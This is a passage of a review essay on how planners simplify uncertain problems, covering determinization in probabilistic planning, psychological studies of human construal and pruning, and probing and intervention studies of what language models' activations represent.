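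Pineda and Zilberstein tested the method on a simulated racetrack with 34,897 states. At each move, the driver can change the car's speed by one unit in each direction. There is a 10 per cent chance that the car slips and the change fails, and a 5 per cent chance that the change is slightly off. The table shows the results for three finishing positions, with one primary outcome per action. Planning time includes replanning.

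| Exceptions planned for (*k*) | Extra moves compared with the best policy | Planning time compared with the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19–35% | about 0.01% |
| 1 | 2–4% | 0.3–1.9% |
| 2 | 1–1.5% | 7–25% |
| 3 | 0.4–0.8% | 48–119% |

Allowing for one exception (*k* = 1) removes most of the loss in plan quality and takes less than a fiftieth of the time needed to plan with the full model. Allowing for three can take longer than solving the full problem, because keeping count of the exceptions multiplies the number of states. With a fixed planning time per move, *k* = 1 gave the best results at limits of up to 200 milliseconds, and the full model needed at least 3.2 seconds to do about as well.

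Adding a second primary outcome was less reliable, since it shortened the drive to two of the finishing positions but slightly lengthened it to the third. On a separate set of tracks, all-outcomes determinization more than doubled the number of moves. Steering errors gave the action "keep the current speed" a small chance of pushing the car in any direction, so the planner could produce a plan in which the driver never accelerates and a series of errors carries the car to the finish.

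The choice of primary outcome can also matter more than the number. In a problem called Triangle Tireworld, a car crosses a triangular road map and may get a flat tyre on any move. Only one route has spare tyres all the way. Pineda and Zilberstein ran ten problems of increasing size, with 50 attempts at each. A planner that assumed no flat tyres succeeded in 30, 10 and 4 attempts on the three smallest problems and never on the rest. A planner that assumed a flat tyre on every move had to take the route with spares. It succeeded in every attempt on nine problems and in 28 on the largest, where it ran out of time. But Pineda and Zilberstein warn that always assuming the worst would do badly on the racetrack, and they found no rule of thumb that works for every problem.

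In *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*, Pineda and Zilberstein (2017) tried every determinization on the smallest problem in a domain and used the best one for the larger problems. The trial took at most about two minutes. In a travel domain, the chosen determinization succeeded every time, while a planner that kept only the most likely outcome almost always failed.

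No single determinization worked well in Exploding Blocksworld. With *k* = 3, Pineda and Zilberstein's planner succeeded in 252 of 500 attempts, compared with 187 and 200 for the two versions of FF-Replan. SSiPP, a planner that solves only the part of the problem near the current state, succeeded in 250. Pineda and Zilberstein reported their planner's best result from four values of *k*, so its lead of two attempts over SSiPP means little.

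### Sampling futures and covering likely surprises

Hindsight optimization keeps the probabilities by planning for many possible futures. The planner draws random numbers that fix in advance how each uncertain event will turn out, solves the resulting deterministic problem, and repeats this with new numbers. To combine the results, Yoon and colleagues suggested recording the first action of each plan and choosing the most frequent one. A later planner, FF-Hindsight, combines the costs of the plans instead.

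The difference matters when failure is a dead end. In the example above, the shortcut works in 95 per cent of the sampled futures, so it wins the vote and the agent takes the same risk as before. If the planner instead counts a dead end as 500 steps and averages over the sampled futures, the shortcut takes an average of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 500 ≈ 26 steps, and the planner chooses the safe route.

Averaging also has a weakness, because each sample gives the planner the outcomes in advance. Suppose a road leads to an unmarked fork where one branch reaches the goal and the other ends at a river, with equal odds as to which is which. In every sample, the planner is given the open branch and takes it, so it estimates that the road always leads to the goal, when a real driver would have to guess and would be wrong half the time. Averaging also takes more time, since the planner has to solve many problems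 for each decision.

Robust FF, which won the 2008 competition, extends its plan to cover more states before the agent acts. It starts with a plan from the determinized model and looks for states outside the plan that the agent might reach by chance. It then plans from those states too, and continues until the probability of leaving the plan falls below a threshold. The agent does not have to replan while it stays within the states the plan covers.

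A threshold on the probability of a surprise applies equally to a dropped block and an explosion. With a threshold of 20 per cent, for example, a plan containing a single shortcut with a 5 per cent chance of a dead end is good enough. Pineda and Zilberstein used that threshold in their 2017 comparison, where their own implementation of Robust FF planned with the most likely outcomes. This implementation succeeded in 187 of 500 attempts at Exploding Blocksworld, the same number as the simplest version of FF-Replan, and ran out of time on the three largest Triangle Tireworld problems. Other versions of Robust FF did better on large Tireworld problems in the 2008 competition, so these results do not settle how good the method is.

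### Replanning in the wrong place

Replanning can be dangerous even when the agent can still reach its goal. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, give the example of a robot on a pavement that, at high speed, has a 10 per cent chance of sliding into the street. If its model leaves out sliding, the robot will have no plan when it slides and will have to make one in traffic. They define a negative side effect of a reduced model as having to replan in a state that a person has marked as unsafe for replanning.

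Their remedy is to use a more detailed model near danger. The planner first takes short random walks through the problem to estimate how likely each state is to lead to an unsafe one. It then includes all outcomes in states where that probability is at least 25 per cent, and only the most likely outcome elsewhere. The extra detail has to cover the states before the danger, because once the robot is in the street it can no longer avoid the danger.

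They tested this mixed model on charging an electric car whose owner may leave early, driving on racetracks, and sailing in changing winds. Each cell below gives the range for a model with only the most likely outcomes, then the range for the mixed model.

| Domain | Average number of unsafe replans | Extra cost compared with the best policy | Planning time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car charging | 12–20; 0 | 28–39%; 5–11% | 31–56%; 21–46% |
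| Racetrack | 21–28; 0–17 | 9–58%; 0.3–17% | 94–99.9%; 92–99.7% |
| Sailing | 10–53; 0–13 | 39–88%; 2–7% | 76–99.8%; 72–97% |

The mixed model is safer and more efficient to follow, and it keeps most of the savings in planning time. But on one racetrack it led to 17 unsafe replans on average, compared with 12 for a model that kept two outcomes of every action. It also needs a person to describe the unsafe states in advance. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein leave detecting them automatically to future work.

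### Planning with learned models

In the competitions, people wrote the list of outcomes for each action. In *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules*, Lang and Toussaint (2010) instead tested FF-Replan with rules that a program had learned from 500 random actions by a simulated robot. The robot moved cubes and balls around a table, and each rule listed an action's possible results and their probabilities.

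Under one learned rule, a ball put on top of a cube usually stays there but sometimes falls onto the table. FF-Replan used this rule to get the ball onto the table, with a plan that relied on the ball falling off. In building high towers from six objects, its average reward was 6.7, while two planners that took the probabilities into account scored about 16. Using only the most likely outcome gave 4.5, even with rules that Lang and Toussaint had corrected by hand. Often two or three outcomes were about equally likely, and sometimes the learning program had split the expected result into several versions that differed only in irrelevant details.

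These results fit the earlier point that a planner tends to choose the actions its model overrates. A learned rule may contain odd outcomes that occurred once or twice in the data, and all-outcomes determinization turns each one into an action that always produces it.

With better rules, all-outcomes FF-Replan can outperform the other planners. When the task was to rebuild a tower of five cubes in reverse order using the learned rules, it succeeded in 2 per cent of trials, while the best of the other planners succeeded in 82 per cent. After Lang and Toussaint restricted by hand which kinds of object each rule applied to, FF-Replan succeeded in every trial. Reversing the tower takes at least ten actions in the right order, and classical planners are good at finding long sequences like this.

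### Uncertainty about the present state

Planners can also use determinization when an agent doesn't know where things are. *POrTAL* (Conway, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that has to bring a cup to the kitchen. There is an 80 per cent chance that the cup is on a desk and a 20 per cent chance that it is near the kitchen. FF-Replan assumes the most likely case, so the robot goes straight to the desk and has to come back if the cup isn't there. Checking near the kitchen on the way would save steps.

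POrTAL keeps a belief state and samples possible worlds from it. For each world, a classical planner produces a complete plan, which the program adds as a branch to a tree of possible futures. The program marks the points where an observation could contradict the plan and makes further plans from them. It then chooses the action with the best average result over the sampled worlds. Because this average covers observations the robot hasn't made yet, the program can choose to look near the kitchen first.

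The tests took place in a simulated office and in a two-floor building, where each lift ride counted as ten steps. POrTAL took fewer steps than FF-Replan in every test in the two-floor building. In the office, it did better when the objects were equally likely to be in any of several places, and at least as well when one place was much more likely. Conway and colleagues think FF-Replan wasted steps by riding to the most likely floor, finding nothing and riding back.

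Conway and colleagues also compared POrTAL with POMCP, which builds its search tree from single actions and random rollouts. When a few locations were much more likely than the rest, POrTAL needed fewer steps with 4 seconds of planning per action than POMCP did with 16, even though POMCP received extra rewards for intermediate goals. POMCP did better in some tests with many equally likely locations. All actions in these tests were deterministic, and nobody has yet tried POrTAL on a physical robot. Conway and colleagues expect it to do poorly when the robot must prepare in advance to avoid a dead end.

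### Competition domains and open environments

Competition domains are good for isolating the effects of a restriction. The planner starts from the same rules that the server uses to simulate the world, so if it fails after dropping an outcome, no other error in the model can be the cause. Researchers can also change whether a failure is reversible while keeping everything else the same.

The frequency of irreversible failures in these domains is not evidence of how often they happen elsewhere, since the designers decide how many to include. *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) notes that unavoidable dead ends are common when actions may fail or resources are limited. The scoring also penalizes these failures lightly. If a planner blows up its table, it loses one attempt out of 30 and the server sets up a new table.

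All these repairs except replanning need a fuller model. A planner can allow for one exception only if somebody has listed the exceptions, and it can sample futures only from outcomes in its model. An agent that books travel on an unfamiliar website has no such list, and if its model never included a double charge, raising *k* won't add one. A language model that predicts a single future for each action has the same problem. Such an agent may still be able to judge whether an action is reversible without knowing how likely it is to go wrong. For example, it can know that a sent email is hard to take back even if it can't estimate the chance that the address is wrong.

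## How people simplify a problem in order to plan

A person crossing town ignores most of what she could see on the way, and ignores different things when cycling than when driving. People seem to decide afresh what to leave out of each problem, whereas determinization always drops the same kind of detail. Psychologists have tried to find the rule behind these decisions. They can't directly observe a person's construal, the simplified version of the problem she plans with, so they infer it from what people remember, look at and do.

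### Value-guided construal

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that people trade the quality of a plan against the amount they have to keep in mind. They score a construal *c* by

value of *c* = *U*(*π*) − |*c*|.

Here *π* is the best plan in the simplified problem, *U*(*π*) is how well that plan does in the real problem, and |*c*| is the number of objects in the construal. According to the theory, called value-guided construal, people tend to use the construals with the highest scores.

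Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Every maze had the same black cross in the middle and seven blue obstacles that varied between mazes. Participants moved a dot to a goal with the arrow keys. The theory's calculation subtracts one point for each step and one for each obstacle in the construal.

Suppose an obstacle blocks the direct route and the way round it takes 14 steps. A person who leaves the obstacle out of her model plans a route straight into it. In the calculation she can't replan, so she pushes against the obstacle forever and loses a point each time. With the discount of 0.99 that Ho and colleagues used, she loses 100 points in total. If she includes the obstacle, she loses about 13 points for the steps and one for including it. Including a second obstacle, far from any sensible route, would lose her another point without improving her plan, so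 the best construal leaves it out.

The experiments measured which obstacles people had in mind:

- After each of 12 mazes, 161 people rated how aware they had been of every obstacle.
- Another 162 people did the same, but the obstacles vanished from the screen after the first step, so they had to plan the whole route in advance.
- A third group of 156 people solved four mazes containing obstacles that mattered to the plan but lay far from the best route. Half of this group then saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to pick the real one.
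- Two more groups, of 167 and 179 people, started with the obstacles hidden and revealed them one at a time by moving the mouse over them.

The theory predicted people's responses on every measure. People remembered the obstacles that mattered to the plan better, were more confident about them, and were more likely to look at them.

People might also remember an obstacle because they stared at it or passed it on the way. Ho and colleagues therefore showed the same mazes to new participants for the same length of time, but gave them the unrelated task of watching for a red dot. Other participants followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route, so they made the same moves without planning them. Value-guided construal still helped to explain the planners' answers after Ho and colleagues accounted for both control groups' answers.

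They also compared the theory with ten other predictors, including two search programs and several measures of distance. They used a version of the theory in which people can change their construal as they plan, with a penalty only for the obstacles they add. On all nine measures, removing the theory's predictions from the statistical model caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit. It came second in the first experiment, where removing an obstacle's distance from the route the person had taken reduced the fit about twice as much.

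This is good evidence that people's attention follows what matters to a plan, but not that they calculate the score. The predictions came from a program that made a plan for each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible construals of a maze and tried every plan in the real maze. Ho and colleagues say they aren't describing how people find a construal.

### Just-in-time construal

A person who worked this way would do far more planning than if she had simply included every obstacle, which is the regress that Russell and Wefald's agent also faced. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, suggest that people avoid it by building the construal while they plan. Their model starts with only the dot, the goal and the central cross, and then repeats four steps:

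1. **Simulate.** Imagine the next move along the current planned route.
2. **Look ahead.** Check the next square in the visible maze.
3. **Encode.** If an obstacle is there, add it to the construal and plan a new route from the present position.
4. **Forget.** Drop some objects that have not been relevant for a while.

This resembles FF-Replan, except that FF-Replan detects omissions in its model by acting, while a person in a maze can notice them by looking and correct her imagined plan before she moves.

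Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data and then ran two experiments of their own. Participants saw a ball hanging above a set of obstacles, predicted where it would land, and then chose which of two positions an obstacle had occupied. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's responses to each object.

| Experiment | Just-in-time | Value-guided |
|---|---|---|
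| 1C: recalling obstacles after planning | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 1D: revealing hidden obstacles, original mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 1E: revealing hidden obstacles, mazes with distant but important obstacles | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 2A: recalling obstacles after predicting a ball's fall | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2B: the same, in scenes built to separate the models | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The results of 1C hardly separate the two models, whose predictions correlate with each other at 0.95. The gap between them is wider in 1D and 1E, but the task may have favoured the just-in-time model. Participants had to uncover obstacles before they could tell which ones mattered, whereas value-guided construal describes a planner who has already weighed them all.

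In 2B the models make opposite predictions. Some scenes contained an obstacle that the ball was certain to hit but that barely changed where it landed. Value-guided construal leaves this obstacle out because including it doesn't improve the prediction, while a just-in-time planner includes it because the imagined ball runs into it. Other scenes contained an obstacle that the ball would hit only about half the time but that would change where it landed. Value-guided construal gives this obstacle a high priority, while a just-in-time planner includes it in only about half of the simulations. The 50 participants remembered the first kind of obstacle better, as the just-in-time model predicts. Chen and colleagues had fixed both models' settings using the data from 2A, so neither model was fitted to the new results.

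In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used teleporters, which moved the ball from an entrance to an exit. Swapping the entrance and exit changed which obstacles the ball would hit but left the scene looking almost the same. People chose the right position for 69 per cent of the obstacles the ball hit, and did no better than chance on those it missed. Their memory therefore depended on the simulated path and not only on how the scene looked.

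However, the clearest evidence against value-guided construal comes from people predicting where a ball will fall. They have no actions to choose, so Chen and colleagues had to adapt the theory to apply it to prediction. In the mazes, value-guided construal and the just-in-time model could differ when a person has two equally attractive routes and an obstacle blocks one of them further along. Value-guided construal includes the obstacle because the blocked route matters to the value of planning in general, but a just-in-time planner never notices it if she happens to start with the open route.

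This also explains why the just-in-time model needs fewer objects. Chen and colleagues generated 40 mazes and compared the model with value-guided construal, a planner that included every object and a planner that used a random construal. They penalized each for the length of its route, the number of positions it searched and the number of objects it kept in mind. The just-in-time model did best under most combinations of penalties for searching and remembering. Value-guided construal did best only when there was no penalty for searching and a low one for remembering. Including everything did best when the penalty for searching was high and the one for remembering was low, probably because a planner that includes all the obstacles never has to plan again. In one maze, the best value-guided construal contained every object, while the just-in-time model used about half of them.

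The method depends on people being able to see the whole scene, or reveal it by moving the mouse, and on objects affecting only what touches them. People can therefore find any obstacle that matters to the next move by glancing at the next square. A glance would not be enough for somebody deleting a shared file that a program in another folder needs, because nothing near the file shows the connection. The scenes were also static apart from a single moving object. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may search their memory or imagination in a similar way when they can't see the scene, but they did not test this. They also expect people in familiar places to start with a construal they already have, such as a few landmarks in their home town.

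### Cutting off branches after a loss

People also save effort by searching less of the model they have. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied pruning, in which a planner stops exploring a branch of possible futures. Their 46 participants moved between six boxes, pressing one of two keys to go to one of two other boxes. Each move brought a known gain or loss. Participants had to make the best sequence of two to eight moves, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences of eight moves.

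Some moves brought a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 points, depending on the group, and a gain of 140 could follow. In the group with the smallest loss, a person who accepted −70 to reach +140 gained 70 points overall. Someone who stopped thinking at the loss would see only −70 and prefer a path that lost 20.

Huys and colleagues fitted a model in which a person may stop looking ahead at any step, with one probability of stopping after a large loss and another everywhere else. For 40 of the 46 participants, the probability was higher after a large loss. Ordinary dislike of losses doesn't explain this. Participants weighted losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, so a loss of 70 points would have felt like a loss of 98. Someone who looked past it to the gain of 140 would still have expected to come out 42 points ahead.

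In the group with the 140-point loss, pruning was harmless because there was always an equally good path that avoided the loss. Participants in the other two groups lost points by pruning, yet they pruned about as much. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex that people don't adjust to its consequences. This fits the data, but with only 15 or 16 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest adjustment. People could also overcome the reflex when few moves remained, taking the path through the loss if the gain came soon after it.

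Pruning differs from leaving dead ends out of a model. A person who prunes treats a bad but recoverable state as if it were final, so she is more likely to miss an opportunity than to run into a disaster.

### How many moves people look ahead

Bas van Opheusden and colleagues reported in 2023 that players of four-in-a-row look further ahead as they gain expertise. Nobody can watch a player do this. Researchers infer planning depth by fitting a search program to the player's moves and finding the depth at which the program's choices best match. In Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, a model of an expert built along these lines searches about five moves ahead. (Researchers have also estimated how far language models look ahead in this game.)

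Collins and colleagues studied what people do before they have any expertise. They created 121 games in which two players take turns placing pieces on a grid, usually trying to get a certain number in a row. The games differed in board size, moves per turn and winning conditions. More than 1,000 people took part, and almost all the games were new to them.

Collins and colleagues' model of a novice tries out each possible move and scores the resulting board, giving credit for progress towards winning and for blocking the opponent. It doesn't consider the opponent's reply. They call this kind of planning "flat". The model then picks a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. To judge a game as a whole, it plays about six imaginary games against itself, choosing every move in the same way. A novice may therefore imagine a game through to the end while looking only one move ahead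 at each turn.

In one experiment, 238 people read the rules of new games and estimated the chances of a first-player win and of a draw. The flat model explained 81 per cent of the variation between games in the average answers, compared with 65 per cent for the expert model and 47 per cent for random play. Half the participants' answers predicted only 82 per cent of the variation in the other half's, so the flat model was close to the limit of what any model could explain. People's estimates were also reasonable, since the result of perfect play accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in them across the 78 games where Collins and colleagues could work it out.

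Another 302 people played some of these games once each. The flat model matched their moves best in 37 of 41 games, counting noughts and crosses. It did worse in games where the first player to complete a row loses, and its advantage over deeper search faded towards the end of a game. Fewer legal moves remain by then, which makes looking ahead easier. Players may also have been more willing to think when the game was nearly over.

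The flat model evaluates about 500 times fewer boards than the expert model, so a novice can use it to decide with little computation whether a game is worth playing. But all these games involve placing pieces on a grid, and most of the participants probably knew similar ones. In a game with unfamiliar goals, a novice might not know what counts as progress, which would make looking one step ahead much less useful.

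### Keeping a simplification for too long

A simplification that worked on one problem can keep people from seeing the solution to the next. Psychologists call the failure to see a new use for a familiar object "functional fixedness". In the standard example, people think of a box of tacks as a container and forget that they could use the box for something else.

*Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023) explains rigidity by the effort it takes to represent each detail of a problem and to switch from one kind of representation to another. The same person can be flexible on one map and rigid on another, depending on how much she would gain by switching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she is used to treating buildings as solid blocks, and that on a new map a passage through one of them would save her three steps. If keeping the passage in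 mind takes as much effort as one step, and starting to think about buildings differently takes as much as four, she does better to walk round. If the passage would save ten steps, she should switch.

Ho, Cohen and Griffiths tested the idea in two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, who could choose between different families of simplified representations. A model with both costs explained when participants planned well, when they planned badly and how long they took. Participants could therefore plan badly even when a better simplified representation was available.

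Rigidity is a particular problem for a person who doesn't know what her construal leaves out. She can't work out that the passage would save ten steps without thinking about the passage, which her construal omits. Her choice can be modeled as a trade-off, but she may never have compared the two options. The just-in-time planner has a similar weakness, because she corrects her construal only when an imagined route runs into an obstacle. Nothing blocks the longer route, so she has no reason to look for the passage.

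### When people ignore or exaggerate rare events

Value-guided construal implies that a planner should sometimes ignore a rare event. The traveller who leaves cancelled trains out of her construal loses £10 on average by not taking the taxi, so she should include them if avoiding the extra thought is worth less than that to her. If the operator cancelled only one train in twenty, the train would be the right choice anyway, so thinking about cancellations would gain her nothing, even though missing the flight would be just as bad.

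When a person leaves an object out of a construal of this kind, they also leave out all of its risks. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) shows this with simulated drivers, who lose 100 points if they hit a parked car. On ice, the car slips to one side with a probability of 0.4, but a driver who leaves out the ice plans as if the car could never slip. The best plan avoids both patches of ice on the road. Some drivers had a learned bias against paying attention to ice, such as a person might acquire in a warm climate. Drivers with a moderate bias crossed only the first patch, and drivers with a strong bias crossed both, at the risk of hitting the parked cars.

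These drivers are programs, so their behaviour shows what the theory implies, not what people do. Experiments on people have found errors in both directions. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes people as giving small probabilities too much weight when they are told the odds. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues reported that people who learned the odds by trying the options themselves chose as if rare outcomes mattered less than they should.

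Small samples partly explain the neglect, and they would have the same effect on imagined experience. Suppose the traveller judged the train by imagining six journeys, about as many simulations as Collins and colleagues estimate for a new game. If one train in ten is cancelled, the chance that all six imagined trains run is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. If one in a hundred is cancelled, the chance is 94 per cent. So even a traveller who imagined cancellations at their true rate would usually plan as if a one-in-a-hundred cancellation couldn't happen. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments on construals and new games didn't test how people plan for rare disasters.

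Neither theory of construal explains why people exaggerate risks. In value-guided construal, a planner either uses an object's true probabilities or leaves the object out, and a small sample misses a rare event more often than it includes it. A warning may add an event to a construal that would otherwise have omitted it. The person then has to decide how much weight to give the event, and may give it too much.

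### Resource rationality and the problem of adjustable costs

Most of these accounts belong to a research programme called resource rationality, which assumes that people make the best use of limited time and mental capacity. Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*, state the principle as a formula. Among the strategies that a person's brain can carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest value of

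expected utility of the result − expected cost of the thinking.

Simon's organism stops at the first option that is good enough, whereas a resource-rational person acts as if she had found the best possible compromise. The two ideas can therefore predict different behaviour given the same limits.

Prystawski and colleagues asked participants to manage a simulated farm by adjusting nutrients, herbicides and pesticides until the fields reached a target state. The ideal strategy changes every input and spreads the work evenly over time. They compared it with strategies that look only one step ahead, ignore some of the connections between variables, or do both. Participants did much worse than the ideal strategy, and these limited strategies described their behaviour better than the ideal strategy or simple rules that were not resource-rational.

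A critic can object that researchers can make almost any behaviour look like the best use of limited resources if they choose how much effort thinking takes after seeing the behaviour. For example, they could say that attention takes a lot of effort for a person who ignores half the farm and little for one who checks everything. The strategies that combined both limits in the farm study had a free parameter for how much effort attention takes, so their good fit is open to this objection. People lost points by pruning, but a defender could still call pruning a good use of limited resources by saying that overriding a reflex takes effort, or that the reflex is useful in ordinary life.

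The best reply is to fix the costs before collecting the data. Ho and colleagues set the cost at one point per obstacle and registered their predictions in advance, and the predictions held for both what people remembered and what they looked at. A resource-rational model can also fail, as value-guided construal did when Chen and colleagues applied its existing settings to new scenes and found a correlation of −0.65. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues found in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* that the best strategy under limited resources depends on the problem. Always exploring the most promising path first, for example, is nearly optimal in some environments but not in others, so researchers can predict when people should change their approach.

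These replies protect particular models more than the general principle. After the failure in 2B, a defender could add a penalty for computing the construal, which would give something close to the just-in-time model. This may be the right correction, but if models can be revised this way, no single experiment could count against resource rationality as a whole. A stricter test would directly change one of the limits on planning, for instance by giving people less time, and compare the change in their construals with a prediction made beforehand. Ho and colleagues list the effects of time limits and computational demands on construals as open questions.

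## What language models' internal states keep and drop

Psychologists have to infer a person's construal from what she remembers and looks at. Researchers who study a language model can record its activations while it works, and can change them partway through a computation to see how this affects the output.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts a fact about a situation from a network's activations. Researchers run the network on texts for which they know the fact, such as which squares of a board are occupied, and record the activations at one layer, or stage of the computation. They fit the probe to some of these examples and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses only weighted sums of the activations. If it predicts the fact much better from the trained network than from an untrained one, the fact is decodable from the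 trained network.

The best-known example is OthelloGPT, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that learned the board game Othello. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* reports that it trained on 20 million move sequences, with no information about the rules or the board, and learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. According to Dubois, a linear probe can read the full board from its activations with over 99 per cent accuracy. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that the results depend on whether the probe has to label pieces by colour or by whether they belong to the player about to move. A probe may therefore fail only because the researchers chose the wrong description of the board.

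A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. The network may compute a fact without using it later, and a complex probe may infer the fact from other information. To test for use, researchers change the activations that encode the fact and check whether the output changes to match.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, edited the internal state of a network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The network receives a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, and predicts the next turn. For each intersection, they averaged the activations recorded when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average to get a direction in activation space. Then, for a taxi one move from its destination, they subtracted the direction for its actual intersection and added the direction for another intersection, also one move from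 the destination but requiring a different turn. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that was right for the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8 per cent of cases when they used the directions of random intersections.

They also tried directions taken from a linear probe. The probe could read the taxi's position with 98 per cent accuracy, but edits along its directions worked at most 59 per cent of the time. This suggests that the directions that best reveal a fact in a network are not always the best ones for editing it.

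### Goal-relevant details and the full state

Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, tested which parts of a situation language models keep while they plan. The models read a description of a row of containers, the objects in them and the agent's location, followed by a desired arrangement. They then had to list the moves, grabs and puts that would produce that arrangement.

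Li and colleagues probed for the variables that different state abstractions require. Predicting the effect of any action requires the contents of every container. Comparing the long-term value of actions requires only what is within reach, what the agent is holding and which stops remain. Choosing the next action requires only the next object and its direction. These cases correspond to the first, third and fifth merging rules described earlier. Othello can't separate these possibilities well, because the list of legal moves reveals most of the board. A network that kept only what it needed to predict legal moves would therefore pass most tests for a model of the board.

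The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024. The model solved 10 per cent of the problems with two worked examples in its prompt, and 89 per cent after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). A probe score of 0 means the probe did no better than random guessing, and 100 means it was always right.

| Variable | Needed for | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
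| Direction of the next object | Choosing the next action | 18 | 92 |
| Which object comes next | Choosing the next action | 36 | 84 |
| Objects within reach | Comparing actions | 44 | 94 |
| Stops still to make | Comparing actions | 3 | 58 |
| Agent's location | Comparing actions and predicting effects | 20 | 99 |
| Current contents of every container | Predicting effects | 8 | 8 |
| Names of the containers | Neither | 24 | 18 |

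Fine-tuning greatly improved the probe's recovery of the variables that matter to the goal, but not of the containers' contents. The probe could also partly recover the later stops, so the model kept more than its next action, but not enough to predict what an arbitrary action would do.

However, these scores come from the activations at the last token, from which the model computes its next action. When Li and colleagues probed a fine-tuned Llama 2 at the words that name the objects, they recovered the containers' contents with a score of 96. A transformer can use its activations at earlier tokens, so the information was still available to the model. The model's situation is similar to that of a person who has the whole maze on the screen but keeps only a few obstacles in mind.

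In the original task, the objects' colours were irrelevant, and probes found no trace of them. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added an action for painting objects and made colour part of the goal. Probes of a model fine-tuned on this version scored 38 for whether a nearby object differed from a given colour, which was the comparison the task required, but only 2 for the colour itself.

Li and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so they can't say whether the models used these variables. They also fine-tuned most of the models on a single kind of task, which rewards dropping whatever that task doesn't require. The best model without fine-tuning, a version of Phi-3, solved only 19 per cent of the problems. It also favoured goal-relevant variables, but by a smaller margin, and kept more of the irrelevant container names. A general assistant may benefit from keeping more,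 because the next question can't be predicted.

### Belief states in activations

A network without access to the full state could represent a belief state instead. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates belief states with a process that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. An observer who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which of the three positions comes next, so her belief state gives each a probability of 1/3.

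Suppose she sees a 1. The process was certain to print it if a 1 was due, and had an even chance of printing it if a random digit was due. The first explanation is twice as likely, so she now gives probability 2/3 to the position where a random digit comes next and 1/3 to the position where a 0 comes next. The table shows what she should believe after reading various digits.

| Digits read | Due to print 0 | Due to print 1 | Due to print a random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
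|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

After "1, 0" and after "0, 1", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A network that only had to predict the next digit could treat the two histories as the same, but it would then predict the digit after that less accurately.

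Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two other processes. The first has three hidden positions, and an ideal observer's beliefs about them form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. A linear regression recovered this pattern from the network's 64 activations, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input. The second process generates two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the network's representations followed the distances between beliefs closely (*R*² = 0.95) and the distances between next-digit predictions much less closely (*R*² = 0.31). This result appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers, so a probe of any single layer would have missed it.

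These networks kept distinctions that had no immediate use, whereas Li and colleagues' models dropped most of the state. The two findings are compatible. Every distinction in these belief states changes the prediction of some later digit, so training penalizes a network for losing it. In Li and colleagues' task, however, the contents of a container that the plan never touches don't affect any correct answer.

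Shai and colleagues tested whether belief states can be decoded from the networks' activations, but not whether the networks use them. They also did not establish whether the networks update their beliefs by the rule an ideal observer would follow. Their processes had three to five hidden positions and two or three tokens. For ordinary language, they expect a full belief state to have more dimensions than the activations, so a language model would have to compress it. We can't infer from the small networks which distinctions it would lose.

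### Planning words in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, but it may already represent a later one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. At the line break, before the model had written any of the next line, they found activity corresponding to words that could end it. When they suppressed one of these candidates and injected another, the line ended differently, so in this case the model was using its representation of a future word. The same edit at other tokens had no effect.

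*What's the plan?* (2026) replaced an elaborate method with steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations. Across many models, steering changed the later rhyme or the model's later answer to a question.

*Where's the Plan?*, by Ma and Rui, reached a more cautious conclusion. They studied more than ten model sizes across the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Linear probes at the line boundary could predict the coming rhyme in all three families, and did so better in larger models. But when they replaced activations from one run with those from another, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to rely on this information. The other models may instead attend to the first line's last word when generating the rhyme.

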